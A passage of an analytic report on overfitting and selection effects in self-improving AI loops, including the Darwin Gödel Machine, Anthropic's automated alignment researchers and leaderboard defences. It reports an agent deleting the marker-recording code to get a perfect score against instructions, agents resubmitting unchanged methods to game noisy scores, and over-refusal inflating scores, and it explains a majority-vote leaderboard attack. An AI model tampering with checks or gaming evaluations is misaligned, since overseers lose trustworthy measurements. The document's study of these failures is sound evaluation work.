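Lucky selection also complicates the SWE-bench results, which look best in the table. In two settings, the analysis found no shortcut or extra computation and so assigned the whole gain to the remainder, but the evolved harnesses did worse than their baselines on the test tasks. Their gains on the search set were only four and six tasks out of 48. A candidate that wins by luck contains no rule that an analyst could disable, so Harness-Delta Attribution counts its gain as possible improvement. A held-out test is better suited to detecting such gains. In the 15 settings outside ALFWorld, the test gain was smaller than the search gain in 13, less than half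 as large in eight, and negative in four.

### OfficeQA: the same questions in a different format

Zhu and colleagues change how the benchmark presents its tasks, which they call the protocol, and measure whether the harness keeps its gain, rather than starting by looking for shortcuts in the harness. The protocol includes file names, the order of search results and the format in which tools return text.

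Their main example is OfficeQA Full, a set of 246 questions about 697 US Treasury documents. More than half of the questions (58.1%) mention a scale such as millions, and 95.2% of the unit statements in the documents come directly before a table. A harness could therefore learn to look for the units in the line before a table, a benchmark-wide shortcut that would also work on held-out questions.

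To test for this kind of dependence, Zhu and colleagues compare the gain under two protocols:

loss of gain = [R(H) − R(H₀)] under the released protocol − [R(H) − R(H₀)] under the changed protocol,

where R is the score, H the evolved harness and H₀ the initial one. If the change simply makes the questions harder, both harnesses should lose about the same amount and the difference should stay near zero. If an evolved harness leads by 8 points under the released protocol and by 3 under the changed one, it has lost 5 points of its gain.

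Their system, Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution (CHASE), makes this comparison part of the loop. After the proposer edits the harness, a second agent called the Challenger suggests eight changes to the protocol. Programs check that each change leaves the questions, answers, documents, tools and scoring intact. CHASE tries two of the valid changes on a separate set of questions, then tests the more damaging one on 24 fresh questions. If the harness loses at least 7.5 points of its gain there, CHASE archives the changed protocol. From then on, the loop rejects any harness that loses more than 5 points of its gain under an archived protocol.

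The first evolved harness, H₁, included an instruction to keep track of units. It also accepted documents that matched any word of a search query instead of all of them. It scored 8.2 points above the initial harness on the 49 search questions. The Challenger's hypothesis was that H₁ relied on the usual positions of units and notes, so it proposed collecting them before each table. Its code only moved each retrieved passage, with the word order unchanged, into a differently named field of the search output and labelled the passage as table context. In this format, H₁ scored 5.1 points below the initial harness, so its gain fell by 13.3 points. On the 24 fresh questions, its gain fell by 14 points.

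The experiment shows that H₁'s gain depended on the format of the search output, but it does not show that H₁ used the position of the units. Zhu and colleagues later ran a version that also moved the units and notes, and H₁'s score did not change (95% interval −3.9 to +3.7 points). They call H₁'s reliance on position a conjecture.

They give no confidence interval for the 14-point loss. The variation in their follow-up test suggests a standard error of at least 5 or 6 points for a comparison on 24 questions, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. The weakness seems specific to H₁. On 76 sealed questions, the initial harness lost 3.5 points from the new format, and the harnesses from Meta-Harness, HarnessCompass and a third system, HarnessEvolve, all lost less.

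### How CHASE steers the search

After the new format entered the archive, H₁ and all three candidates from the second round broke the 5-point limit. The table shows gains over the initial harness on the 49 search questions.

| Harness | Gain, released format (points) | Gain, changed format (points) | Loss (points) | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | +8.2 | −5.1 | 13.3 | No |
| Round 2, changes to search and control | +15.3 | +9.2 | 6.1 | No |
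| Round 2, changes to instructions | +9.2 | +3.1 | 6.1 | No |
| Round 2, both | +15.3 | −2.0 | 17.3 | No |
| Round 3, both (selected) | +4.1 | 0.0 | 4.1 | Yes |

CHASE therefore returned to the initial harness and gave the proposer the reasons the candidates had failed. In the third round, the proposer wrote a harness that first requires every important word of a query to match and accepts partial matches only when the search finds too little. This candidate stayed within the limit, and CHASE selected it.

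The limit also excluded a second-round candidate that changed search and control, even though it gained more than the selected harness in both formats. Its gains were 15.3 and 9.2 points, compared with 4.1 and 0.0 for the selected harness. CHASE ran each question twice, so one attempt was worth about 1 point. The rejected candidate had lost a net six attempts out of 98, and the limit allowed four. The rule limits how much of a gain may disappear, regardless of how much is left. A gate that ranked candidates by the smaller of their two gains would have kept the rejected candidate.

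On the 76 sealed questions, the selected harness scored 68.9% in the released format, compared with 68.0% for the initial harness. In the changed format, the selected harness scored 68.0% and the initial harness 64.5%. The intervals for both differences include zero, so CHASE avoided H₁'s weakness but did not clearly improve on the starting point. Its search also used 2.4 times as many tokens as HarnessCompass's.

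Syn-Ledger, a benchmark built by Zhu and colleagues, gives clearer evidence of a shared shortcut. It has 320 arithmetic tasks, each with twelve documents, two of which contain the numbers needed. In the released version, those two documents usually have short file names, sit near the top of the folders and search results, and share other convenient features. In a neutral version, the other ten documents are just as likely to have these features.

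HarnessEvolve checks its updates on held-out validation tasks. On 208 sealed tasks, it gained 11.7 points in the released version and 3.0 in the neutral version. The interval for the difference runs from 2.4 to 14.9 points. The held-out tasks shared the layout and showed almost four times the gain that remained without the shortcuts.

Comparing gains is less reliable here because the two versions differ so much in difficulty. The initial harness scored 82% on the released version and 15% on the neutral one. Some of that drop would occur without any shortcut, because the relevant entries are often deeper in a file in the neutral version and the agent can open files only six times. CHASE gained 5.3 points on the released version and 23.1 on the neutral one, perhaps partly because a starting score of 15% leaves far more room for improvement than 82%.

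When Zhu and colleagues changed the markup around the issue text and the order of fields in tool output on 21 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points, a difference of five attempts out of 105. The CHASE harness's gain fell from 11.4 to 10.5 points, but the intervals for the differences between the two systems' scores include zero.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much gain a harness could lose if every shortcut disappeared. The proof assumes that the archived changes together remove all shortcuts, which nobody can check on a real benchmark. The limit also includes an allowance for chance, which is √(8 ln 160 / 76), or about 73 points, with 76 questions, two protocols in the archive and 97.5% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 16,000 questions, so the theorem is of almost no use for judging gains of the size found here.

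### Is the ALFWorld program overfitted?

The 503-line program is an excellent solution for someone who only wants software that plays ALFWorld. It solves 93% of new games, including types of task that were absent from the search, and costs almost nothing to run because it needs no language model. Its score fell by only 7 points between the search and test games, so it had not memorised particular cases.

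A researcher might instead want a harness that helps a small model follow instructions in unfamiliar homes. The gain is worthless for that purpose, even though the code and the ALFWorld score are the same. The program can handle only sentences that fit its patterns and objects in its vocabulary. The model never runs, so the program also provides no evidence that harness evolution made the model more capable.

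In the notation of the first section, V (performance over all ALFWorld games) went up, but V* (performance on the tasks the user cares about) may not have changed. Testing on another thousand random ALFWorld games would not distinguish between the two descriptions, because the expected score is about 93% under both.

An evaluator could learn more by rewording ALFWorld's instructions, renaming its appliances or putting objects in unusual places. Each change would reveal a different dependence, especially if an agent that does use a language model were tested alongside the program. Ding and colleagues expect rules based on matching text to break after even small changes, but they report no such test. The results would also need interpretation, because some of what the program contains is ordinary knowledge about homes, such as the fact that fridges cool food.

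LiveMath is an easier case, since a mathematician with a new problem has no list of options to choose from. OfficeQA is harder because a harness may reasonably depend on certain fields if a company's search tool always returns them. Zhu and colleagues would then not let the Challenger change those fields. H₁'s sensitivity to the output format would not matter to that company, but it would matter to anyone planning to use the harness with another search tool.

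Evolving a harness on tasks from a different source than the test benchmark avoids having to name each shortcut in advance. *TransHarness* (2026) describes experiments that ran the search on 100 independent tasks and then tested the frozen harnesses on two public benchmarks. In one comparison, Meta-Harness scored 4.1 points below the base harness, and the *Self-Harness* method scored 0.3 points above it. The loop in *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) still accepts candidates based on validation cases from the search datasets, but the paper reports transfer to other datasets separately.

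Mixing benchmarks during the search, as Xu did, gives weaker protection. A rule that looks for LiveMath's recurring option has no effect on other tasks, so it would still raise the overall score on a mixed search set.

### The analyst's judgement

Harness-Delta Attribution depends on someone judging which rules are shortcuts. An analysis agent proposes them, and a person reviews how it matched the computation and which rules it disabled. Ding and colleagues do not report how often two reviewers would agree. Missing a shortcut makes the remainder too large, while disabling a legitimate rule makes the overfitting share too large, so O is a lower bound only if every disabled rule was a shortcut.

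The warning about long patches in the SWE-bench harness could be classified as overfitting or as legitimate guidance. Many software teams prefer small fixes, so a reviewer might consider it good advice with arbitrary thresholds. In that case, overfitting would account for none of that harness's gain instead of 23%, and the remainder would rise from 54% to 77%.

AHE's gain on CREATE requires a similar judgement. The benchmark's score rewards long lists of varied answers, so AHE told the model to give at least eight and to continue if it stopped too early. Ding and colleagues attribute most of the gain to extra computation, but another analyst might say the harness exploited the scoring rule.

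Shortcuts can also be hard to remove cleanly. SkillOpt and Meta-Harness gave the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, similar recipes for ALFWorld, yet the overfitting share was 44% for SkillOpt and 93% for Meta-Harness. The harnesses differ in other ways, but part of the gap may arise because a table in a program is easier to delete than advice spread through a page of instructions.

CHASE can measure a dependence without finding the rule responsible, which is useful when the first explanation is wrong, as it may have been for H₁. People must still decide which parts of the protocol may change, and a shortcut may exist even if the search finds no damaging changes.

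Its checks also rule out any change to the questions or answers, and the LiveMath pattern is in the answers. Rewording the recurring option would defeat Meta-Harness's text search, but a model given SkillOpt's instructions would still recognise and choose it. To remove the pattern, someone would have to notice it and write new questions in which that option is sometimes wrong.

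## Two loops whose gains were checked on other tasks: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Anthropic's automated researchers

Researchers have checked the results of two loops on tests that the search did not use. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are agents that train smaller models to behave more safely.

### An archive instead of an incumbent

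The DGM takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with benchmark scores. The initial agent was a language model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model stayed fixed while the agent edited the code around it.

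The DGM has no incumbent. It keeps an archive and adds every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. In each of 80 rounds, it draws parents from the archive at random, with probabilities proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's benchmark score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has explored less. An agent that scores 50% and has nine working children has about the same chance as an untried agent that scores 20%. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of one of the parent's failed tasks and proposes an improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. A successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides the search by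 the productivity of whole clades, meaning an agent together with its descendants.

The archive keeps changes that help only later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. When Zhang and colleagues always branched from the highest-scoring agent, the final score was 39.7% instead of 50.0%. Always branching from the latest working agent gave 23.0%. One SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, and they reported repeated runs only for the second benchmark, so luck may explain part of these differences.

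An archive postpones the promotion decision but does not remove it, since someone still has to pick the best agent at the end.

### More tasks for promising agents

Running every agent on a full benchmark would have cost too much. On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, which showed whether it could edit code at all. Agents that passed this stage attempted another 50. Those that solved more than 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted 140 more. The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming exercises in several languages. There, an agent had to solve more than 40% of 10 tasks before it could attempt a set of 50.

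With this procedure, most of the money goes where precision matters. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error falls from about 6.5 points on 60 tasks to 3.5 points on 200. But the 200-task score includes the 60 tasks that the agent had to do well on to qualify for the full test. If luck raised its score on those 60 by 10 points, its total would be 3 points too high. Only the 140 added tasks are free of this effect, and every agent that qualified was tested on the same 140.

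The 200 tasks also cover a narrow range. They come from only three of the twelve repositories in SWE-bench Verified, and 153 of them are from Django.

The prompt for o1 contained the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and the results of running them, though it asked for improvements that would work in any repository. The coding agent never saw those tests while solving tasks, and Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised solutions. Because the search used the private tests, a score on these tasks still cannot serve as an independent test.

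### Which gains came from the search tasks

The DGM used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve tasks during the SWE-bench search and o3-mini during the Polyglot search.

| Test | Initial agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) | Tasks used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0 | 50.0 | Yes |
| SWE-bench subset, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | Yes |
| SWE-bench subset, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | Yes |
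| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0 | 38.0 | Yes |
| Full Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | Partly |
| Full Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | Partly |
| Full Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | Partly |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | No |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | No |

The best-known result, a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, was measured on the tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues report no score for the other 300 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

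The two sets of Polyglot figures can be used to estimate the optimism gap. The agent gained 24 points on the 50 search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, which includes those 50. If its score on the search tasks stayed the same in the full evaluation, its score on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%, and the gap is about 10 points. Selection alone could produce that gap. With 50 tasks, the best of nine equally good agents with independent scores would look nearly 10 points better than it is. Three runs of the search reached an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but this shows only that the search score is repeatable.

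On SWE-bench, the evolved code also helps other models, but on the same tasks, so this cannot be used to detect overfitting to those tasks. On Polyglot, the Claude models gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three tasks each. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. However, if the two agents' results differ on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error is about 3 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero. Most of the Polyglot improvement may have been specific to o3-mini.

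The strongest evidence of transfer is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, which is more than four standard errors on the same assumption. It scored close to the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of transfer.

The transfer is plausible because many of the changes were general. The DGM added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing an exact piece of text, and it made the agent try again if its patch was empty or changed only test files. It also added workflows that make several attempts and use a model to choose among them. The best agents cost more to run than the initial one, and the experiments didn't include a baseline that used the same amount of computation. Some of the gain on both benchmarks may therefore come from extra attempts.

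Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. On tasks in other languages, the resulting agent performed about as well as one evolved on all the languages, and better than Aider, a coding agent built by people. This suggests that the gains did not depend on Python, but the tasks were not entirely new, because Polyglot repeats some exercises across languages. For example, an exercise called "wordy" appears in Python, Java, JavaScript and Rust.

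### A perfect score from deleted markers

In a separate experiment, the DGM tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. A checking function then searched the model's text for these markers, whose presence there meant the model had imitated a tool call. The score was averaged over three SWE-bench tasks and had a maximum of 2.

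One variant scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checking function then found no markers, although the model could still invent tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and found that such gaming was more frequent when they did not. Hiding the functions was not enough, because the agent's own code produced the records that the functions checked. New tasks would not have exposed the problem either, since the agent would have scored perfectly on all of them. An evaluator could prevent this particular trick by recording tool calls outside the code that the agent can edit.

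### What Anthropic's agents could change and see

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents were therefore not improving themselves, but the loop involved the same problem of choosing among many candidates by their scores.

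The agents submitted programs that trained the small model and returned its new weights. They could choose the training method and data, alter the model's internal activations or change how it generated text. They could not use benchmark data, copy answers from themselves or a stronger model, or generate data with a larger model. A monitoring model read the code and rejected programs that broke these rules. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

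The agents knew the names of the three to five search benchmarks and the small model's initial scores, but they never saw a test question. After each submission, an evaluator returned the share of the possible improvement achieved on each benchmark,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed across the three gaps, so a method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% would score zero. The agents also learned whether the model had passed a check on its general capabilities, and could see the other agents' results on a shared leaderboard.

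Some agents exploited the noise in these scores. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became the reported method.

### How the researchers chose and tested a method

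For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues picked the method with the best score on a held-out benchmark from among the leading methods on the leaderboard. The agents knew that such a benchmark existed, but they did not know which one it was and could not access its data. Because Chen and colleagues used the held-out scores to select the method, they treat the benchmark as a validation set for that method.

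Their separate test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the unwanted behaviour over one or more turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The selected methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length. They also remained effective on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

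The researchers separately report held-out results for the top-ranked methods, which they had not selected using those results. These methods beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours. If each method had an even chance of doing better or worse, this would happen about once in a thousand times. For power seeking and privacy, though, the held-out cases came from a benchmark that also supplied search cases, so a shortcut that worked across that benchmark could have improved results on both sets of cases.

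Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two behaviours, with 100 conversations per method.

| Method | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Under Petri, the middle-ranked method already achieved nearly all of the improvement. For deception, the reported method did no better than the middle-ranked one, and the lowest-ranked method was worse than no training, even though its search score was positive. The reported method closed 82% of the gap on the search benchmarks but moved the Petri score little more than a quarter of the way to its best value. These scales differ, so the difference between the two figures is not an optimism gap.

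The flattening is consistent with overfitting late in the search, but Chen and colleagues also offer other explanations. There may be nothing more to learn from the search benchmarks, or models this small may be unable to improve further with so little training. Gains may also be continuing too slowly to detect with four methods per behaviour.

### Overfitting without seeing the questions

The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from runs that used a single benchmark for the search. A team working on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in data, received scores only from Open-Prompt-Injection. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks that the main experiment used for the search, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively.

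The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team using a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When they tested each team's winner on three other benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hiding the test questions did not prevent these agents from overfitting to the benchmark. They used its name, its scores and background knowledge to find methods that worked on one type of attack. As with ALFWorld and LiveMath, more questions from the same source would probably not have exposed this overfitting. Using several benchmarks made narrow methods less successful, and a method got no credit under the geometric mean if it left the score on any one of them unchanged.

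Refusing more requests was another easy way to raise the score. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for accepted methods. Some models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

### What the capability check allowed

The capability check used 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 instruction-following tasks (IFEval). A trained model failed only if its 95% confidence interval on any of these benchmarks fell entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, the intervals were wide enough that a model could drop by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass.

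IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of the drops was large enough to fail the check, but a drop in all ten is strong evidence of a real decline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. The abstract of an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the methods as "preserving general capability", which became "largely preserving" in the later abstract.

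A stricter check would set an acceptable loss, such as 3 points, and require evidence that the true loss is smaller. This would need many more questions, but it would prevent a noisy test from making a harmful change look acceptable.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea but could not test and revise it. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper's appendix gives 82% for the agents' best method.

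The comparison favoured the agents. Their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. They had also received feedback from the benchmarks used for the comparison, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without any feedback. For three behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The geometric mean is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so it especially penalises methods that nobody has had a chance to adjust.

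Chen and colleagues make the first two points themselves and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources. Scoring both groups' methods on the held-out benchmark or under Petri would have reduced the agents' advantage, although the humans would still have had only one attempt.

### What each check could detect

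| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| DGM with another model, same tasks | Code that helps only one model | Overfitting to the tasks |
| DGM on the full Polyglot benchmark | Overfitting to the 50 search tasks | Shortcuts shared across Polyglot |
| DGM on another benchmark | Shortcuts specific to the first benchmark | Gains from extra computation; shortcuts common to both |
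| Anthropic's held-out benchmarks | Methods that work only on the search benchmarks | Selection effects, once the score decides which method to report |
| Petri | Methods that work only in benchmark formats | Harm outside the behaviour under audit; errors by the judge |

Petri was useful as a separate test only when it was kept out of the search. But in two further experiments, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues used it to guide the search, scoring ten types of harm together. They added limits on excessive refusal and on signs that the model knew it was being tested.

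The best accepted method for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The winner only just met the refusal limit, and the winner for the larger model met it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Because the margins were so thin and there were hundreds of candidates, the winners needed a second check on new conversations.

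The experiment closest to self-improvement also used Petri for the search. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only the ten behaviours they measured and does not establish overall alignment. The 65% is probably also inflated because it is the best score from more than 50 attempts.

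## Competition leaderboards: Kaggle, ImageNet and the Ladder

Some of Anthropic's agents overfitted to benchmarks whose questions they never saw. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have faced this problem for much longer. Kaggle, a website that has hosted competitions since 2010, keeps the test answers secret but lets participants submit predictions repeatedly. Its public leaderboard shows each participant's best score on one part of the test. The final ranking comes from a private leaderboard, which uses the other part and stays hidden until the competition ends.

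### How scores give away the answers

Suppose the public leaderboard uses 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and a participant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50%. The participant keeps the lists that scored above 50%, reverses every answer in the others, and submits the majority answer across all the lists for each case. This list scores about 60% on the leaderboard but is right only half the time on new cases.

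The 10 points follow from the number of cases, n, and the number of random lists, k. A random list's score has a standard error of 1/(2√n), which is 0.5 points here. After the reversals, the lists score on average √(2/π) standard errors, or 0.4 points, above 50%. Each list therefore has about a 50.4% chance of being right on any one leaderboard case.

With 1,000 lists voting on a case, the expected number of right votes is 504, with a standard deviation of √k/2, or about 16. The majority is right unless the count falls more than 4 votes below its expected value. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. In general,

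leaderboard score ≈ Φ(√(2/π) × √(k/n)) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the last step holds when k is much smaller than n. The square root of k appears because the surplus of right votes grows in proportion to k, while the chance variation in the count grows only as √k. The square root of n appears because each list's advantage shrinks as 1/√n.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list (%) | Majority vote (%) | Accuracy on new cases (%) |
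|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3 | 53 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 51.6 | 60 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 51.9 | 79 | 50 |

Picking the luckiest of 1,000 lists gains only 1.6 points. The rest of the gain comes from adapting to earlier results, even though only the final submission does so. To keep the gain from 1,000 lists down to 1 point, the leaderboard would need about a million cases.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. This leaves half as many votes, so the example above would reach about 57%. The paper proves that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), even if the leaderboard reports each score with an error of up to 1/√n. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to prevent the attack. In a simulation with 4,000 public labels, the usual leaderboard reported a strongly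 inflated score, while accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed close to 50%.

The participant in this example only needs to know whether each list scored above or below 50%, so replacing exact scores with yes-or-no answers would not stop the attack if the threshold stayed at 50%. A threshold that rises with the best score reveals much less. Only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, and a majority vote over those would score about 52%.

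### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, updates the leaderboard only when a submission beats the best score reported so far by more than a minimum step, η. It then shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the participant learns only that the submission did not beat it by more than η.

With a step of 2 points and a reported score of 50%, a random list in the example would have to score above 52%, which is four standard errors above chance. The probability that any of the 1,000 lists does this is about 3%, so the participant would usually have nothing to base a majority vote on.

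Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the difference between the reported best score and the true score of the best submission so far. The score can rise at most about 1/η times, so a complete record of the feedback needs only the time and size of each rise. This leaves few enough possible histories for a standard statistical correction to cover all of them, including every submission that a participant might have made in response. With a suitable step, the error is at most of the order of

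(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The error bound now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. But it shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases instead of the usual four. With 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 16 points with 95% confidence. That is larger than the 10 points that the majority vote gains on an unprotected leaderboard. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 5 points would require about 350,000 cases, whereas about 2,100 would be enough if all 1,000 candidates were fixed in advance.

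Some of this error is unavoidable, since Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap to this bound with a randomised version of the Ladder whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4.

Participants also lose information about small improvements. If the step is 2 points, a change that adds 1 point looks the same as a useless one, and a participant may discard it. Blum and Hardt therefore proposed a practical version that sets its own step from a paired comparison. A submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. They call this test a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated use or adaptive dependence.

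In the simulated attack, this version kept the error within the range expected from the luckiest random list. They also reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the rerun shows that the Ladder did little harm, but not that it prevented overfitting.

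*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a flaw in the Ladder allows severe overfitting when the sample is small. The 100-question coin-toss benchmark from the first section shows how a proposer can still learn about the answers. There, a greedy gate let the proposer learn one answer per round. A Ladder with a 3-point step would reject every single-answer change. But if the proposer flips four random answers at once, there is about a one in sixteen chance that all four were wrong, in which case the score rises by 4 points, enough to pass.

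Several participants working together can also get around the limit. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with M accounts raises the number of cases needed for an error of ε to roughly M/ε³. A self-improving system creates a similar problem when it runs several searches against one benchmark and shares results between them.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets analysts check results from a training set against a hidden holdout set. It compares a candidate's average score on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training score, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from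 a budget B. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a candidate scores 62% on the training set and 60% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 62%. If it scores 70% and 60%, the algorithm returns a figure near 60% and uses up one unit of the analyst's budget. The majority-vote attack fails because random lists score close to 50% on both sets, so the algorithm keeps returning training scores.

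The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one case can affect the answers. An analyst who sees only such answers cannot easily fit the quirks of particular holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all of m answers are within τ of the truth until B candidates have overfitted the training set. The number of holdout cases required is of the order of

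(ln m/τ²) × B,

with a better dependence on B, close to √B, when the budget is large. Apart from constants, the first factor is what m candidates fixed in advance would need. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of the candidates overfit.

The theorem's constants are so large that with 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, it requires about 69 million cases. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants rather than the tightest ones, so a sharper analysis would need fewer cases, but no agent benchmark is close to this size. The budget is also poorly suited to a loop whose candidates often overfit the search set. HarnessCompass and AHE both had estimated optimism gaps of several points on SWE-bench, and gaps like these would use up the budget quickly if the threshold were small.

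### What happened on real leaderboards

The worst case was rare in competitions run by and for people. A meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues (2019), which Bertran and colleagues summarise, compared the public rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which participants could see and respond to, with the final rankings on separate test data. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting across a broad range of competitions.

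In one exception, a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, a team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to semi-automatic tuning, in which the team adjusted its parameters to raise the public score. The team's results peaked sharply on the public test but not on the private one. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, found that submissions sometimes overfitted the public leaderboards, so it uses the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions in which public and private scores differed most. Such differences can also arise because one set of cases happens to be harder, as Blum and Hardt suspected in the photo competition.

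Research benchmarks have no private leaderboard, and researchers had selected models for years on the same test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) therefore built a new test set in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collecting images by a process as close as possible to the original one. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models, but newer models with higher original scores lost less.

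The same four researchers extended the work to ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

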